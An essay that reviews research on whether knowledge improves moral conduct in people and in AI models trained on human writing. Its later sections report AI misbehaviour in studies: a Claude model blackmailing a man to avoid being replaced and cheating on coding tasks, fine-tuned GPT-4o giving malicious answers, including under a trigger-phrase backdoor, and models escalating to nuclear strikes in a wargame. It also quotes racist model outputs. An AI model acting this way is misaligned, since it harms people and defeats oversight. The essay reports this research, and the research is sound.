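It seems odd that fifty minutes of ethics can change what students eat when thirty years of it has so little effect on professors. Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two explanations. Professors may eat much as their colleagues do, whatever they come to believe, while a class can change students' idea of what people around them do. Professors may also be set in their ways, having made whatever changes philosophy would inspire in them back when they were students.

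A simpler explanation is that the two findings hardly conflict. The class reduced the share of purchases containing meat by about seven percentage points. Ethicists were eight points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat at their last evening meal, but in a survey of that size such a gap could easily be due to chance. The survey could therefore have missed an improvement among ethicists as small as the one in the students. Philosophers who didn't specialise in ethics were slightly less likely still to have eaten meat, so even if the gap is real, studying ethics may not explain it.

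### Learning about past wrongs

The imagined machine would be an expert on history rather than ethics. For *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013), the psychologists Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter gave Black and White American students a list of statements about past racism, some true and some invented, and asked which were true. They also asked how much racism the students saw in present-day events and institutions. White students were worse than Black students at telling the true statements from the invented ones, and they saw less racism today. The difference in knowledge statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much racism the two groups saw.

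Black students may have known more history because they had experienced racism and wanted to understand it, in which case knowing the history might not have affected how much racism they saw. But in an experiment by Courtney Bonam and colleagues (2019), White Americans who heard about the federal government's part in creating segregated Black neighbourhoods afterwards saw more racism in American institutions than those who had not. This makes it less likely that the students' own experience of racism is the full explanation.

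This is good evidence that knowing the past can correct people's picture of the present, but it doesn't show whether they act on what they notice.

Teachers of the Holocaust usually hope to teach more than accurate perception. Facing History and Ourselves, an American organisation, trains teachers to use the collapse of German democracy and the Holocaust to discuss prejudice and responsibility. Schultz, Barr and Selman (2001) compared thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds who took the course with others who didn't. Racist attitudes and self-reported fighting declined among those who took it, relative to the rest. The schools were not chosen at random, so keener teachers could explain some of the difference. Barr and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned about sixty high schools to have their teachers trained or not. Students in the schools with trained teachers reported more tolerance of people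 with different views and were better at explaining historical events.

These results are encouraging, particularly the second, but they come from a programme that does far more than pass on information. Its students also talk about being left out at school and about times when they stood by while someone was bullied. If a boy fights less after the course, the change may be due to what he learned about 1933 or to a good teacher who got him to think about the classmate he had been hitting. To find out, researchers would need to compare the programme with an equally well-taught course on the bare facts, and even then they would mostly rely on teenagers' own reports.

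### Intelligence and prejudice

Knowledge seems more likely to cure prejudice than any other fault, and clever people do tend to express less prejudice of some kinds. Gordon Hodson and Michael Busseri (2012) used two British studies that had followed more than 15,000 people from childhood. Those who scored lower on intelligence tests as children expressed more racist attitudes as adults, largely because they were also more likely to hold socially conservative views.

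But researchers had mostly asked about groups that liberals tend to like. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) used a survey of nearly 6,000 Americans who had rated 24 groups, including some that conservatives tend to like. People who scored lower on a short vocabulary test, the study's measure of ability, were more negative about groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people, while those who scored higher were more negative about groups such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. Vocabulary depends on knowledge as well as intelligence, so the result bears quite directly on the hope that knowledgeable minds will be free of prejudice.

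The two kinds of dislike may not be equally bad. People can choose their politics, and to some extent their religion, but not their ethnicity, and it is often reasonable to dislike a movement for what it stands for. A person who scored well on Brandt and Crawford's test might therefore be less unjust than one who scored badly, even if both disliked the same number of groups. But the finding does count against the idea that ability makes people less hostile in general, since clever people seem to dislike those who disagree with them much as everyone else does.

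Geoffrey Wodtke (2016) found a gap like the one among ethicists when he studied White Americans' attitudes to race. Those with greater verbal ability were more likely to support racial equality in principle, but no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to support several of the policies meant to bring it about. Self-interest probably explains part of this gap, since many of these policies might have disadvantaged them, although a person can favour equality and honestly doubt a particular policy.

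### Educated Nazis and their opponents

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. Otto Rasch had two doctorates and commanded one of the mobile units that were already shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet Union. Nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi party, a far higher proportion than in the general population.

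These men show that education doesn't make murder impossible, but they aren't evidence that it makes murder more likely. Reinhard Heydrich, who called the meeting, invited people because they ran ministries and police departments, and the German civil service recruited its senior staff largely from men with law degrees. A meeting of equally senior officials on a routine subject would also have included many men with doctorates. To learn anything about the effect of education, we would have to know how many educated men had refused such careers, and those men weren't at Wannsee.

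Dung cites evidence for the opposite view, the outstanding researchers who left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. This comparison also suffers from selection bias. Many of them were Jewish and had little choice but to leave, and famous scientists had offers from foreign universities that a Jewish tailor did not. Once abroad, they could criticise Hitler without fear of arrest by the Gestapo. A few, such as the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, left although no law forced them out, and their cases support Dung's point much better.

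Aaronson makes a bolder claim about those who stayed, writing that the Nazis with professorships were "mostly mediocrities" who resented colleagues like the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideas. This is hard to judge fairly, because learning that a thinker was a Nazi can make us rate him lower. Aaronson says the philosopher Martin Heidegger is exactly the sort of person he would have expected to become a Nazi, but plenty of philosophers who detest Heidegger's politics consider him among the most important philosophers of the twentieth century.

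He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people. The Allies did gain from the scientists Hitler drove out. But they also depended on Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army and had recently shot or imprisoned many of its own thoughtful people.

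Planck's case also shows how much a person's conduct can differ from his judgement. He stayed in Germany and led its main scientific society until 1937, trying to protect what he could. The physicist Paul Ewald remembered him opening a new institute in Stuttgart, which required a Nazi salute. Planck twice raised his hand halfway and let it drop, then finally raised it fully and said "Heil Hitler".

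A fairer test would compare people who had similar jobs and choices but differed mainly in what they knew. Research on professors in 1930s Germany comes closer to this than Wannsee or the list of émigrés does. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that ethicists were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party. Selection may have affected this result too, since the government's dismissals had changed who was still a professor.

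The pharmacologist Otto Krayer was one of those who refused. In 1933 the authorities offered him a chair in Düsseldorf after removing its Jewish holder. Krayer was not Jewish and had good professional reasons to accept. He wrote back that he thought the dismissals unjust and could not take the post, and the government barred him from German universities. Other academics accepted chairs vacated in the same way, though they knew as well as he did what had happened to the previous holders.

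## What do machines trained on the human record take from it?

Otto Krayer's refusal to take a dismissed colleague's chair survives in writing, and so do the words of academics who welcomed the dismissals. A language model trained on enough text will learn from both, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of both. People who expect a machine to be morally superior by default assume that it would learn the facts in this record without picking up the fear, anger and prejudice, an assumption researchers can now test on real models.

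### Learning a prejudice and having one

Suppose a model in pretraining reaches a newspaper letter from 1910 that begins, "Women must not have the vote, because". It can predict the next words well only if it has learned what opponents of women's suffrage tended to say. If it had no trace of their attitude, further training would tend to instill it.

A model can represent an attitude without holding it, just as a novelist can write a convincing racist without being one. Researchers can check whether an attitude affects a model's decisions when nobody has asked it to play a part, although nobody can look inside the model and check its sincerity. If a model always recommends the man when a man and a woman are equally good candidates, the woman loses the job whether or not the model believes anything about women.

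The classic demonstration that machines learn human attitudes from text is a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. They examined word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. The vectors were built from a huge collection of web pages. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, a harmless association. But European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and women's names were more strongly linked to family and men's to careers. From the same text, the system had also learned facts, such as which occupations employed the most women.

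Developers have since trained chatbots not to express such attitudes, with partial success. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where a sample of the defendant's speech was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models more complimentary when researchers asked directly about Black people, but it had not removed the hidden negative associations with the dialect.

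Newer models don't always reproduce the prejudices of the historical record. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 screen job applicants, and added realistic details such as a description of the company. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. This may be an overcorrection from later training, though nobody has shown this. Either way, the models were biased, because an applicant's name affected the outcome.

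A model can also absorb values that aren't hostile to anyone. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, had an "American accent" in its morals because its training text was mostly in English and from the United States. When researchers asked it to summarise part of Australia's firearms law, which puts collective safety above individual entitlement, it reframed the law to fit American arguments about gun rights.

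### Models that stop in 1913

Researchers can also study what a model takes from the historical record by changing the record it is trained on. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models they trained only on text from before a fixed date. *A Language Model from 1913* reports cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of training text. A modern chatbot can imitate an Edwardian gentleman, but instructions can't reliably remove its knowledge of the century that followed. Göttlich and colleagues compare such a chatbot to a historian of the Munich Agreement who can't forget the war and the Holocaust.

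In the project's published sample answers, the 1913 version chose a man over an equally qualified woman for a job, partly on the grounds that women were apt to be influenced by their feelings. It also answered that slavery conflicted with the Declaration of Independence. Both views were respectable in 1913, and the model had no basis for predicting which one later readers would find shameful.

The best-known example on race is talkie, a larger model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on English-language text from before 1931. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was no, on the grounds that this would harm the child, and it included the statement that "Black and white should be kept separate". They also quote output describing women as intellectually inferior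 to men. The answer about the professor is disturbing partly because it is calm and appeals to a child's welfare, much as defenders of segregation did.

Models can also absorb associations about empire from their training texts. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, in which masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by about five to one. They then mapped how closely the model associated fifty words related to civilisation and empire. "Progress" fell near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it fell near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". Such maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits what historians know about how Victorians justified their empire.

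*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger, more capable model made the prejudice sound more scholarly but no more accurate. It wrote in the style of a statistical report and invented the statistics. Within three lines, it gave figures of 700,000 foreign Jews and 82,000 in total for the whole province.

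These examples call for some caution. Researchers often choose striking answers, and *Wieszcz-XIX* reports only one sample from each model for the loaded phrase. When its larger model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it produced a harmless birth notice. The models learned from published texts that libraries had scanned, which leave out most people's opinions. And talkie does not reliably represent 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that it once named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current American president.

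Modern values can also get into a model trained on old texts. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to hold a conversation, but then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, judge its answers during further training. They accept that this made its behaviour more modern. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a stricter method for another model, TypewriterLM, whose training answers could contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. Even so, the model had learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to a long-running series that a library had filed under its pre-1913 starting date.

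Conversations with talkie can still change how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or a modern model and to predict its answers to moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to the modern model. Talkie's answers were evidently worse than many participants had expected from people of that time, though the researchers warn that the model can't show what people in 1930 actually believed.

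A defender of the morally superior machine could reply that these models were trained on too little of the human record. The full record includes the arguments that discredited segregation and the lives of women who proved the 1913 model wrong, and modern chatbots do condemn both prejudices. This reply is reasonable and suggests that more history helps. But when chatbots condemn these prejudices, they agree with most of the recent writing they learned from and with their developers' wishes. A model that reproduced the best opinion of 1913 would have seemed enlightened on the evidence available then. If we are making mistakes that few people have yet written against, a model trained on our writing will probably make them too.

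### Does a model have preferences of its own?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have fairly consistent preferences, though a model that has read every opinion might be expected to have no consistent opinion itself and simply agree with whoever is asking. They asked models to choose between pairs of possible events drawn from a list of 500. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options, since a model may just favour whichever comes first.

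They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method each event *x* has an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, which allows for wavering. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 0% or 100%. If a model chose at random, or preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, no set of scores would fit well.

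The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Circular preferences became rarer as models grew more capable, and occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest. The preferences themselves were less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved from a terminal illness and their home country, then calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives, and ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

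Researchers inferred GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life from a fitted curve, without asking the model about that trade directly. The curve gives saving *N* people a score of *a* ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each group. If *a* is the same for two countries, the implied ratio of lives is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their *b* values. When a model's choices depend little on the number of people saved, *a* is small, so even a slight preference between countries produces an enormous ratio. The result may therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers rather than contempt for Americans.

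The forced choice is another problem. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o mostly expressed no preference on questions of this kind when given that option. A person made to choose between saving a stranger in Osaka and one in Ohio might also pick one without valuing that life more. But a system that allocates medical supplies sometimes has to choose, and a consistent preference for some people over others would then lead to deaths.

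Even if the preferences are real, the study can't show where they came from. GPT-4o had been through extensive post-training, so its choices may reflect the human record, its developers' decisions, or both. The improvement in consistency also doesn't imply better values, because a model that always ranked lives by nationality would fit the equation perfectly.

### Emotions that may not be felt

The imagined machine is supposed to be free of fear and anger as well as prejudice, and the evidence about those emotions is rather surprising. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They all worked with Anthropic, which makes the model.

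According to Çelebi (2026), the researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "appreciative". They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, then fed the stories back in, recorded the activity inside the model, and extracted a pattern for each emotion. They then checked whether the patterns also appeared when nobody had named an emotion. For example, when a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker.

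To test whether these patterns affect behavior, the researchers artificially strengthened some of them. In one test, the model acted as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and knew an embarrassing secret about the man responsible. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Sometimes it cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a composed tone didn't mean the pattern was inactive.

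The experiments measured behaviour, so they leave open whether Claude feels desperation or anything else. An internal pattern could make blackmail more likely with or without an experience attached. A model has to track emotions to predict what people will write, since a frightened man and a bored one finish a sentence differently. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may be a story character's or the user's. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human characteristics, so they may naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

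The man who received the blackmail threat would have little reason to care whether the model felt desperation or only imitated it. A model that learned from desperate people's words may do some of what they do, despite the hope that a machine without feelings would not. The same research is encouraging in one way, because engineers who decide to do so can measure these patterns and weaken them more directly than anyone can weaken a soldier's fear.

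### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found by accident that it can be quite easy to change a model's values without changing what it knows, which should be hard if knowledge determined values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it a little further training) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for computer code with code that had security flaws, which the assistant did not mention. None of the examples concerned history, politics or ethics.

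The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a historical dinner party. On eight such questions it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of its answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and one listed leading Nazis as dinner guests. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

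Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it to teach a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself; it also mattered that the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them but seldom expressed malice unprompted. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, although its knowledge was the same in both cases.

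They called the effect "emergent misalignment". A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported harmful answers in as many as 50% of cases for the most affected model. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside a model and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary pretraining text, it was most active in the words of morally dubious characters. The bad code seems to have taught the model little about wickedness that it hadn't already learned from human writing, and mainly to have changed which of the characters it had learned it was imitating.

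Later work supports this explanation. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, produced models that gave bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise the models for changing on other subjects. Without that penalty, the models became bad in general, which was easier to learn. In another experiment, from December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless biographical details that match Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The model's thorough knowledge of history allowed it to recognise him, and it began to answer as Hitler and gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

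### Grok and the search for truth

In July 2025, for example, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with a post that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok recommended Hitler. It also made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and later apologised.

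The company blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. The new instructions included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and matching the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. These are the company's own explanations, but if they are correct, a few sentences were enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler without removing any of its knowledge of the Holocaust, which was as extensive as its competitors'.

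In a television interview in April 2023, Musk proposed an AI that would seek the truth above all and try to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe us out, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. Grok's behaviour in July 2025 doesn't quite refute him, since he could say, and roughly did say, that it was flattering its users instead of seeking the truth.

A deeper weakness of the theory is that curiosity protects people only if something else rules out cruel ways of satisfying it. An entomologist may find a beetle fascinating and still pin it to a board. A machine that was curious about people might want to keep some of us alive, perhaps in conditions that made us easier to study, and it could learn a good deal about human endurance by torturing them. Nor would a love of truth make the machine care what happened to anyone, though it would make the machine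 reluctant to accept the falsehood that a conspiracy of Jews runs the world, and that reluctance would have helped in July 2025.

### Is decency easy to bring out?

People generally express better morals in their writing than they show in their behaviour. Accounts of massacres mostly come from people who think massacres are wrong, and even perpetrators tend to claim that they were defending themselves or bringing civilisation. Children's books, sermons, obituaries and advice columns praise patience and honesty far more often than cruelty. An article in The Free Press Journal raises the concern that the more faithfully an AI learns humanity, the more faithfully it may learn our capacity for immorality. But a model trained on all this writing will also know thoroughly what a decent person sounds like.

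Several findings suggest that developers need to do little to bring that character out. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models that had only been pretrained a short instruction and three sample answers before each question, including a refusal to help with something harmful. The stronger models answered about as well as their post-trained versions. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment.

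Emergent misalignment has a hopeful interpretation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, called the original result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If teaching a model to write secretly insecure code also makes it praise tyrants, the model has apparently learned to group both as bad. Teaching it to be good in some ways might therefore make it good in many others, so developers would not have to anticipate every case.

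This is a serious argument, and probably the best one for optimism about machines trained on human writing. It depends on somebody training the machine in the right direction, since training on the bad code worked just as effectively in the other. The character that emerges is also decent by the standards of the writing it comes from. For example, talkie was trained on etiquette manuals and then on Claude's judgments of how well it followed instructions, and it recommended segregation in polite language.

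Pressure may also change which human patterns a model follows. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, agree that models tend to be cooperative by default, because most everyday human dealings are. But the record also contains ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps, and they argue that a model under threat may fall back on what people have done when the stakes were high and the other side was weak. In their view, training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but leaves the coercive ones in place. They go too far in treating blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary bargaining, since naming a price isn't a threat. They also offer no experiment of their own, but the emotion research fits their suggestion about pressure.

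It is hard to measure how much of a commercial chatbot's good behaviour comes from post-training, because developers rarely release the version from before it. Post-training clearly has a large influence on which character users meet. As a small example, the patterns for the emotions "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after post-training, while those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" were less active. But post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining, which can also matter a great deal.

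In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues pretrained fairly small models on text that differed only in what it said about AI. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could behave well or badly. A model trained on an ordinary selection of text chose the bad option 45% of the time. A model also trained on many invented documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Post-training narrowed the difference between such models but did not remove it.

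Small models choosing from a list of answers are very different from a machine with complete knowledge of history. But the 45% score is one of the few direct measurements of what a model does before anyone has trained it to behave well, and it is poor. Researchers improved it to 9% by adding documents they had written for that purpose, so they were still shaping the model's values, but at an earlier stage.

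## Do today's systems judge and act better than people?

Most comparisons between AI and people use finished products, which developers have already put through post-training. Some researchers think these products have surpassed people. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He says a person can read only so many books, while a model "basically knows the Internet".

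Hagendorff is talking about moral judgement. Researchers can test that by asking a model what is right, but to test conduct they have to give it a task and watch what it does. The results differ a good deal.

### Advice as good as an ethicist's?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 Americans to rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 of these dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly different in nuance. In an earlier study by the same group, 501 Americans slightly preferred the moral explanations of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those of ordinary people.

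Because raters with no training in ethics might miss subtle mistakes, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited business students and a panel of academics and clergy as well as laypeople. They tested GPT-4 on 20 of Appiah's columns, all published after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised his answers. Raters didn't know who had written each answer.

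Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other raters saw both answers and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was clearly more than chance, though there were just eleven experts.

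Meincke and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that raters would not simply be choosing between two writing styles. Its training data included many of his earlier columns too, and Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". A passable imitation of a good adviser is still useful to someone who needs advice quickly and can't get it from Appiah, but it is weak evidence that the model judges better than the people it learned from.

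### Why approval is a weak test

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer because Appiah thought about it for longer than the rater. Meincke and colleagues discarded only judgments made within 20 seconds, so they would still have counted a rater who skimmed a dilemma and two replies in half a minute.

Style can also affect the ratings. Dillion and colleagues found more moral and positive wording in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's, and thought this might explain part of its advantage. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults, who did not know the source, rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the model's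 writing style.

Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect their judgments. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people agreed more with justifications they thought were human, regardless of who wrote them. Meincke and colleagues found something similar in a larger experiment with 642 participants. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather have it from a human expert. Among those who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the authors' names were attached and 46.3% when the names were hidden, though the advice was the same.

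Another problem with using approval to test a chatbot is that developers already use people's ratings to train it. Researchers who ask other people for ratings are therefore testing it on something very close to what it was trained to do. High ratings may show only that it has learned what people like, so we would want other evidence before calling it wise.

Even careful, unbiased raters could not detect moral superiority in the cases where it matters most, those in which most people are wrong. Suppose a newspaper in 1955 had printed a letter from a man in love with another man, with two replies. One told him to see a doctor, and the other told him there was nothing wrong with him. Most readers would probably have preferred the reply that sent him to a doctor.

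### Biases larger than ours

Researchers can test a model without raters by checking whether its verdicts change when nothing morally relevant has changed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule.

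The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did, which counts in the models' favour. A model can't take a holiday, so it loses nothing by recommending giving one up for the neighbours, but the participants were only answering a questionnaire, so they lost nothing either.

In dilemmas about rules and results, the models showed more omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing even when action would be better. If a vaccine would save a thousand children but kill one, someone with a strong omission bias would withhold it, because they would feel responsible for the one death but not for the thousand. Many people are inclined to reason this way, and some philosophers defend a version of it.

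Another bias is harder to defend. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, while people did not. If a woman who had discovered that her friend's husband was having an affair asked such a model whether she should tell her friend, it would probably say no. It would probably also say no if she asked whether she should keep quiet, which amounts to the opposite advice. Maximilian Maier told PsyPost, for *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that models are good at giving answers that seem compelling, but that this doesn't make their advice sounder.

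Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an even smaller change, relabelling the two options in a dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", was enough to alter models' verdicts. They concluded that earlier claims about how well models' moral judgements match ours do not hold up. That conclusion may be too sweeping for models built since then, but the finding is a good reason to distrust any study that asked each question in only one way.

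### Do more capable models agree with us more?

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on the same kind of dilemma. Larger open models tended to make choices closer to human ones, but newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than the versions they replaced.

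Most of the GPT-4o models favored the same groups as people did, but often by far wider margins. In the table, 0.4 means respondents were 40 percentage points more likely to spare the first group than the second.

| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
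| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.2 |

This study and a 2026 paper by Takemoto are the main evidence Myers and Everett cite for their remark that more capable models agree more with human moral intuitions.

A model that agreed perfectly with people would be only as good as the average respondent, so the test can show that a machine is similar to us but not that it is better. Some of the disagreements may count in the machine's favour. People strongly preferred to spare the young, while an ethics commission appointed by the German government decided in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age. People also slightly favoured the fit over the overweight, while the GPT-4o models leaned slightly the other way. To match human preferences more closely, the models would have to spare overweight people less often.

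Most of the models in these comparisons are now two or three years old. Even the March 2026 study of Appiah's column used a model from 2023. Current models would probably write better advice and may be less easily confused by labels, but raters would still judge the advice by what they already believe.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Tests of how models act use newer models, partly because only recent ones can act for long without help. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

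On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions. These ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and the model's choice didn't have to match its announcement.

Payne reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes with smaller nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached that level or higher.

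| | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks the threat of a strategic strike above tactical use, so a model that made the threat but launched nothing would seem to count as having crossed the threshold for tactical use too.

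All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the game escalated at random. Payne included this feature to represent accidents and unauthorised launches. No model surrendered or made even a small concession in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

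In its game against a copy of itself, Claude described an extremely dangerous spiral, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would encourage its rivals. On the next turn, it wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but it still threatened a strategic nuclear strike. If a general had written this in his diary, we would conclude that he fully understood the danger.

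GPT-5.2 showed more restraint, at least in games without a deadline. It reached the nuclear threshold in only 17% of those games, wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral while conventional responses remained, and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won six out of eight. On the last turn before one deadline, it ordered several nuclear strikes but still specified military targets and ruled out population centres. The accident rule then turned its order into all-out war. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch everything it had at the other side's cities.

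### How much a game can show

No one actually dies in Payne's game, and the models presumably had enough information to tell that it was a game. People who would never hurt anyone in real life will wipe out a continent in a board game.

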